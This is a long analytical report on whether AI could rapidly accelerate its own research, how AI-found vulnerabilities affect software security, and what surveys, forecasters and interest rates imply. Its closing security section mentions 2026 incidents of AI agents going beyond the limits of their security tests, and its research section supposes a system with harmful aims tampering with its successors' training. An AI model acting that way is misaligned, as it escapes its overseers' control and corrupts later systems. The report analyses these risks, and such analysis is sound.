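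Most of these studies measure how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run the model. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Together with three estimates based on training, this suggests that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so r comes out barely above 1. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Forethought's main argument assumes, the same calculation would give an r of about 2.7.

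Chan and colleagues also note that the estimates of r come from years when companies were buying far more chips, and that some software ideas work well only with a great deal of computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r could therefore be lower than these estimates suggest.

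The true r could also be higher, because most estimates, like Forethought's 25-fold figure, leave out improvements made after the main training run and count a more capable model only as more researchers. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which could bias r in either direction.

### Compute for experiments

Limited computing power, like diminishing returns, could stop the loop. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Millions of AIs doing research on the same chips might spend much of their time waiting.

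The condition that r exceeds 1 does not account for this problem. If AI raised research effort a thousandfold overnight, progress would be about 125 times faster with an l of 0.7, even before any feedback. The gain would be much smaller if thinking could not replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which unlimited superintelligent researchers, with today's computing power, would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

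The 30-fold limit assumes θ = −0.2 and depends heavily on that value, which is Jones's measure of how well thinking can substitute for computing power. If thinking and computing power start with equal weight, the limit is 2^(−1/θ), which is 32 when θ = −0.2 but only 2 when θ = −1, the value Jones's evidence suggests for other sciences. If θ is zero or higher, there is no limit.

Even a fixed limit would allow a short burst of faster progress. Suppose unlimited AI labour initially made software progress 30 times faster, the supply of chips stayed the same, and b was 1. The first three months would yield about 17 months of progress at today's pace. The next nine months would yield only about nine more, because ideas would have become much harder to find, and progress would keep slowing after that.

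In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers can replace computing power in AI research by examining how companies changed their use of each as relative prices changed. The result depends on whether useful experiments can stay small. If they can, the feedback loop could continue. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient software would not remove this problem, because it would increase the effective size of experiments and of the largest runs by the same factor.

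Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. But Cunningham and colleagues report that software for training at the largest scale has improved about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. They also give an extreme example in which better software helps only until it reaches the level that the available training compute can use, after which no new method has any effect until the company gets more chips.

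### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Chan and colleagues' derivation assumes that AI does all of the research. While people still do part of it, the bottleneck rule applies.

Tadepalli objects to adding up researchers as though they were interchangeable. Under the usual equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates improvements in efficiency (the work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do) from improvements in capability (the share of tasks it can do).

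A lasting acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research is still held up until people finish theirs. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. He assumes a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each time the task length AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work people still do.

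A lasting acceleration requires both the capability and efficiency values to exceed 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

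The margin for capability is less secure than it looks. The trend Tadepalli uses implies that AI would take over more than nine-tenths of the remaining human work each year, but Anthropic's figures suggest a slower rate. The company estimates that AI completed 1% of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The rest therefore shrank by about a quarter in five months, which would be about half in a year. At that rate, Tadepalli's formula gives a capability figure of about 1 instead of 3.45. Anthropic's definition differs from his and five months is a short period, but the comparison suggests that the tasks left to humans could still be the tighter limit. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

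Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Halperin and others found, in a July 2026 paper, that automation could overcome these bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware. The result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

AI may also improve some parts of its own design much more easily than others. Eliminating a process that uses half the computing power would make training only twice as efficient, by the bottleneck rule. Similarly, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", so a sudden acceleration might soon end.

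The acceleration could also be narrow. Because results are easy to check in AI software and mathematics, AI might become extremely good at both while improving slowly in fields such as biology. A rapid acceleration of AI research would then do less to speed up technology as a whole.

### The length of a training run

Training a leading model can take three months or more. This is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, in which the third doubling takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. For doublings to come that fast, each training run would have to bring several of them, or companies would have to improve existing models without training new ones from scratch. If every run took at least three months and brought exactly one doubling, progress would never exceed 1.5 times today's pace.

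Companies have some ways around this. They already improve existing models with further training, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs and experiments. No one knows how much time these methods could save.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the loop once. In his example, AI doubles its own speed in two years, then again in one year, then again in six months. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years. The equation behind the 17-month calculation likewise implies infinitely good software after about 19 months. Nobody expects this to happen, but it shows that the equation must fail at some point.

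Ord proves that infinite growth in a finite time is possible only if the generation time, meaning the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules it out. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation might bring a larger improvement than the one before. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle at a much faster steady rate once the generation time could not get any shorter, and then level off near some limit. Slow training runs therefore rule out the most extreme outcome, but they could still allow years of progress to happen in months.

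Phil Trammell's point that some work cannot be done in parallel applies here too. Forethought concedes that this point could undermine its argument. Economists have tested the usual equations on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. When applied to millions of AI researchers, they imply that unlimited labour would bring unlimited progress, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence.

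### What companies report about their own research

The available figures show a rapid change in how AI companies work:

| Measure | Change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
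| Share of research computing that OpenAI uses to run AI for internal coding | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff | about 4-fold | staff estimates |
| Productivity of technical workers in early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | workers' estimates in a METR survey |

All of these are self-reported, and none measures how much sooner improvements to AI arrive. More code does not always mean more progress, and OpenAI's figure describes an input to research that could have started from almost nothing. Anthropic's 26% figure is more careful than a count of lines of code, because the company divided its research and development into 378 task categories and weighted them by staff time. But it has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

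Trials give better evidence than self-reports. A 2025 trial by METR found that AI made experienced developers slower when they worked on open-source software. This shows that impressive tools do not necessarily save time, but the trial used the tools of early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones, so it provides little evidence about productivity now.

Tests of research ability also show both progress and gaps. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better about half of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, a task with a clear measure of success. They do worse at complicated debugging, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours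 or days.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn this evidence into a test. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the company gets no more chips or human researchers. The intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe requires such an acceleration, but also requires more than that, since a self-sustaining acceleration might still be slow.

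Their calculation measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It has three parts:

1. Software efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and so has research effort. Doubling effort therefore roughly doubles efficiency.
2. Historically, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort. This works out at roughly 15% for each point.

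The actual gain seems to be smaller than the threshold requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's survey figures would imply a gain of only 2 to 4% per point.

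An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain from AI had come in the last eight points, the gain over those eight would be well above 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the benefit of each point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. Another cited estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the gain that Anthropic's staff reported but above the gain implied by METR's survey. However, if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's spending on AI coding suggests, the threshold would be higher than 15%.

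Chan and colleagues also conclude that current gains fall short of the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They consider an intelligence explosion possible and consistent with the evidence, and think that even full automation of AI research within a few years deserves serious attention. Several of them work for AI companies, which have better information than outsiders but also a commercial interest in how people see their products. Their conclusion that an explosion is possible seems reasonable, but the evidence does not show that it is likely, because r may be below 1 and nobody has measured how much the need for experiments would limit automated researchers.

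### Whom the speed-up would help or harm

Faster AI research would bring forward the benefits and dangers of faster technology in general, and it would also enlarge the advantage of whoever is ahead. If research at every company were ten times faster, a company three months ahead of its rivals would lead by what is now two and a half years of progress. Governments could gain or lose military advantages in the same way.

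Outsiders might not see this happen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected public release. Those models would be valuable to competitors, and serving customers would take computing power away from research. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so their views may not be typical.

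People inside the companies could also lose track of the work. As AI takes over more of the research, staff have fewer chances to notice mistakes and may lose the expertise to correct them. A system with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors by tampering with their training. AI could also speed up safety research, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

The companies already have much of the information that would make these risks easier to foresee. No public data show how much they spend on running AI for research, or how that compares with their spending on staff and experiments. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate r properly or tell whether a burst of progress comes from AI's own work or from buying more chips.

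## Software security: attackers and defenders with the same AI

Outsiders can see more of AI's effect on software security than of its effect on AI research, because a government institute tests the models' hacking skills and software projects publish their fixes. Attackers and defenders both work on computers, so neither side has to wait for lab work or vaccine production.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone misuse it, for example to read private files or take control of the computer. AI that gets better at finding these flaws helps both attackers, who can use them to break in, and defenders, who can write patches, changes to the code that remove them. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to make it usable and needs only one victim. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell whoever maintains the program, wait for a patch and then get everyone who runs the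 program to install it.

### How quickly the models improved

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate, given in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

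It is hard to say how much better the models are, because the test is now almost too easy for them. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can generate on each task so that it can compare old and new models, so the results understate what the newest ones can do.

AISI's other test is closer to a real attack. The model has to carry out an entire attack on a small simulated company network, which in one case takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. A newer version of Mythos later completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed an attack on a second network, which every earlier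 model had failed to do, in 3 of 10 attempts. These results show that AI can carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it can get past a competent security team, because the model starts with access to the network and nobody is defending it.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own code before attackers had an equally good tool. In June it announced about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

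Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. These are the company's figures about its own product, and partners mostly keep details of the vulnerabilities secret until users have had time to install the patches.

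Mozilla, one of the partners, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A single release that month fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. At 25 a month, 423 fixes would have taken about 17 months, so the speed-up that month was about 17-fold.

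AI was only partly responsible for this. More than 100 people contributed code, and staff worked long days to write, review and test the patches. Mozilla had also built software around the model that tests each suspected bug, so that it can discard those it cannot reproduce. Its earlier experiments with older models had produced too many false alarms to be useful.

The count also overstates how exposed Firefox was. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla doesn't normally check whether a bug is usable in practice. Mozilla's records show that the models repeatedly tried one way of breaking out of the browser's protections and failed, because engineers had already blocked it with a design change. Such changes can block many attacks at once, including some that use undiscovered flaws.

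### The queue for repairs

Open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, has had a much slower response. Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's early count of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives a later one:

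| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three a day, patching them all would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The actual time would probably be shorter, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch and maintainers will decide that some of the flaws don't need one.

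Findings can also wait for human review before they are reported to maintainers. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, and confirmed 94% of those they checked. Anthropic calls this review the bottleneck. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without it, so those reports may contain more false alarms.

In May, Anthropic said that open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. They had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them by then, so the average probably leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code were much quicker. Users of a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source patching seems to be limited by maintainers' time.

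The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. There is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but doing so leaves outsiders unable to check most of the claims.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found 202 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%, so counts of serious flaws that rely on Claude's ratings are probably much too high. In 18 cases,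 someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

### Can both sides move at machine speed?

Chan and colleagues argue that in mostly digital fields such as this one, threats and defences could both advance as fast as AI does and keep pace with each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that defenders could even gain the advantage. When both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help the attacker, because the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds, but when both invest a great deal, it helps the defender, who can find nearly everything. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

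A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows why. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. If defenders repair everything they find, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, attackers have nine usable flaws. They have 25 at 50%, nine at 90%, and one at 99%. Better AI for both attackers and defenders would therefore make security worse at first and then much better.

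But this assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If only a share s of the flaws they find are fixed on a given computer, attackers have 100 × p × (1 − s × p) usable flaws. When s is 12%, the share of reports with a patch in Anthropic's November figures, and both sides find every flaw, that comes to 88. Whenever s is below one half, better searching by both sides helps the attackers. The calculation is crude, since real attackers often need several flaws at once and new code keeps adding flaws. Still, it suggests that defenders' advantage depends on repairs at least as much as on AI.

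*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) makes this objection about installing patches. It says most companies are "trailing-edge organizations", with old software, few security staff and slow procedures. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. That year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

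Companies like these have survived partly because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change that by making attacks cheaper, letting less skilled people attempt them and making the culprits harder to trace. An organisation once too unimportant to attack might then become a target. Attackers would also need less time to turn a published flaw into an attack, so what used to count as prompt patching would be too slow.

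Chan and colleagues concede in a note that human procedures could slow defenders down. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tried to speed up the American government's procedures by ordering federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and put off less urgent ones (CISA, 2026). The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. But Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies had 180 days to start meeting them, even the three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws. The deadlines do not apply to private companies.

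### What attackers have done so far

If AI had already given attackers a large advantage, they should be exploiting many more flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that 45% more vulnerabilities were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to be exploited rose only 10%, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 within a month of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation did fall, from 120 days to 80. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities.

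Data from another security company look worse. Rapid7 (2026) reports that newly exploited vulnerabilities jumped from 8% to 40% in the second quarter of 2026, and that attackers exploited 146 newly published serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The 2025 rise came before Mythos Preview, so the strongest models cannot explain it, though weaker ones might have contributed. Both companies sell protection or information to worried customers and so benefit from alarming findings, which makes Garrity's unexciting results a little more persuasive.

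These figures don't measure money lost or services interrupted, and evidence of an attack often appears months after it happens. But they are enough to show that the surge in attacks Murphy and Stone predicted was not clearly visible by mid-2026. So far, their description of slow organisations has been more accurate than their forecast.

Whether attack or defence has gained more also depends on the definition of the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to the difficulty of attacking or the extent of the damage, among other things. AISI's tests suggest that attacks have become easier for anyone with access to the best models, but there is no good evidence yet that this has increased total damage. AI can also do harm without a human attacker. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits of their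 security tests.

Nobody can say how many attacks early access prevented, because there is no comparable group of organisations that went without it while attackers had the same model. It clearly helped Firefox users who installed the updates. For open-source software, the benefit depends on how long the head start lasts, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that applies to hacking skills, defenders would have a head start of about four months. That was enough time for Mozilla to make hundreds of repairs, but nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, seven out of eight vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

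## What surveys, forecasters and bond markets expect

The cases so far show what AI and earlier technologies have done, but not whether a much larger speed-up is coming or how it would turn out. Surveys record what AI researchers expect, and forecasting groups make predictions that anyone can later score. Bond prices reflect, less directly, the expectations of investors with money at stake.

### What AI researchers say

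Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about an argument close to Forethought's claim. The argument describes a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technology as a whole starts to advance more than ten times faster within five years. A majority of respondents gave it an "about even" or higher chance of being broadly correct.

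A different wording in the 2016 survey produced a more cautious answer. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technology worldwide would improve dramatically faster, for example ten times faster, within two years of human-level AI. The shorter deadline explains some of the difference. People may also find it easier to agree with an argument they have just read than to arrive at the same probability unprompted.

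AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table compares it with the 2023 round, using figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
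| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | by 2047 | by 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could take over every occupation | by 2116 | by 2098 |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 10% |

The second and third rows should give nearly the same date, because an occupation is a set of tasks. In the 2024 survey they are 56 years apart, and the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Turning the answers into dates also takes judgement. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must choose a curve to fit to each person's answers and then a way to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The dates are therefore best used to compare one round with the next. Between rounds, the date moved 5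 years earlier in the second row and 18 years earlier in the third.

The doubling of the extinction figure overstates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question. The spread of answers is more informative than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

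Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 survey asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three questions and 10% for the other. This suggests that small changes of wording matter little, but all four questions still put extinction in the respondent's mind. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when another survey let AI researchers name their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

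### Do individuals expect extremes?

AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page on a betting site, quotes the question in full. Researchers who believe AI will probably turn out either very well or very badly should give high probabilities to both ends of this scale and a low one to the middle.

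In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts concludes that few people are confident optimists or pessimists, and that people usually have both high hopes and serious fears.

This is a weaker claim than saying that individual answers have two peaks. Someone who gives 20% to each of the five outcomes has serious fears, but their answer has no peaks, and an answer of 5%, 30%, 40%, 20% and 5% has a single peak in the middle. Averages across respondents can't show whether individual answers have two peaks, because a mixture of confident optimists and confident pessimists would produce two peaks in the average even if no individual's answer had them. Finding out requires counting the people who gave more to each extreme than to the middle, which is possible because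 AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2023 answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether faster AI development would be better. When asked in 2024 which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take part in the 2024 survey, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate the strongest models. A more recent poll, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, had only 103 respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% of them thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and 35% thought this was between 3 and 25 years away.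 Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good, and 10% thought it would be extremely negative.

### Forecasts that can be scored

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a regular panel of experts what will happen by specific dates, because answers about extinction or the distant future are hard to check. It puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

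In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

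Respondents also forecast METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected it to reach 8 hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

The two expert forecasts are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, so a median of 2030 implies a marked slowdown. Different experts may have been thinking of different obstacles, and people often find it hard to extend exponential growth in their heads.

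AI Futures, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that task lengths were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, from the same starting point, task lengths would reach about six hours by the end of 2026 and eight by early 2027.

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 that, as Field and colleagues note, has gained traction among AI researchers. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than any human within about a year. The scenario has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control of AI, but a small group of people holds enormous power.

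Both groups have short track records. When AI Futures graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. FRI's panel, by contrast, seems to have underestimated progress, at least in mathematics. Its experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter put it at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Alpöge's proof came 14 years before the deadline. A single event can't show that 30% was wrong, but it counts in favour of the optimists.

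The same experts disagreed just as widely about medicine. The top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10%. Clinical trial results will gradually show which group is closer.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described three scenarios for AI in 2030 to its panel. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. An expert who saw a 50% chance that nearly half of the panel would choose it, and otherwise expected nobody to, would also have answered 23%. Many summaries, including Wladawsky-Berger's, say instead that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. FRI corrected the wording in its own report after criticism from readers.

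### Faster AI, modest growth

In 2026 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public what AI would do to the American economy. Participants judged how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was by 2030, then forecast the economic effects of each. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the results for investors. Participants expected slow progress to add almost nothing to annual growth, and moderate progress 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even in the rapid case, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

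That would still be a large change. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the fastest scenarios could bring growth not seen since the Second World War, with a smaller share of people working. But this growth is far below the productivity growth of about 12.5% a year that Forethought's tenfold speed-up of technology would mean.

Such forecasts could be right even if research speeds up enormously, because companies need time to adopt new inventions and 2030 is close. They could also be too low if economists are extrapolating from a long period in which no technology changed the growth rate much. Klement suspects AI specialists are partly promoting their own industry. They may also know more about it, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

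### What interest rates could reveal

People lose nothing by answering a survey carelessly. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish look instead at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. They argue that real rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

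Consider someone deciding whether to lend money for a year. The money will be worth less to them when it comes back, for up to three reasons:

1. People are impatient and prefer to have things sooner. Suppose this is worth 1% a year.
2. If they expect to be richer next year, extra money will matter less to them then. A common assumption, called log utility, is that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, being 2% richer makes an extra dollar about 2% less valuable.
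3. They might not be alive to spend it. An 8% chance of extinction within the year makes saving about 8% less attractive.

The lender needs compensation for all three, so

real interest rate = impatience + growth + yearly chance of extinction

In ordinary times this gives 1% + 2% + 0 = 3%. If everyone expected growth of 10%, the rate would be 11%. It would also be 11% with ordinary growth and an 8% yearly chance of extinction. A very high rate would therefore be a sign that investors expected something extreme, but not of whether it was good or bad.

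Long-term real rates were far below 11% when the economists wrote. They concluded that investors did not expect either kind of transformation within about thirty years, and that anyone who did expect one should think the market was badly wrong. Some evidence supports both halves of the argument. Real rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, and Americans in the 1980s who thought nuclear war was likely saved less.

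However, the argument works much better against confident predictions than against moderate ones. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that rates will jump from 3% to 11% in ten years and stay there. By the same formula, a 30-year bond should yield about 4.7% today instead of 3%, which would be easy to notice. If they see a 10% chance, it should yield about 3.3%. Government borrowing, central banks and an ageing population can all move rates by more than that. A 10% chance of extinction, the median answer in the 2024 survey, would add only about 0.35 percentage points to interest rates if spread evenly over thirty years. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against the timetable of *AI 2027*, but compatible with what most AI researchers say.

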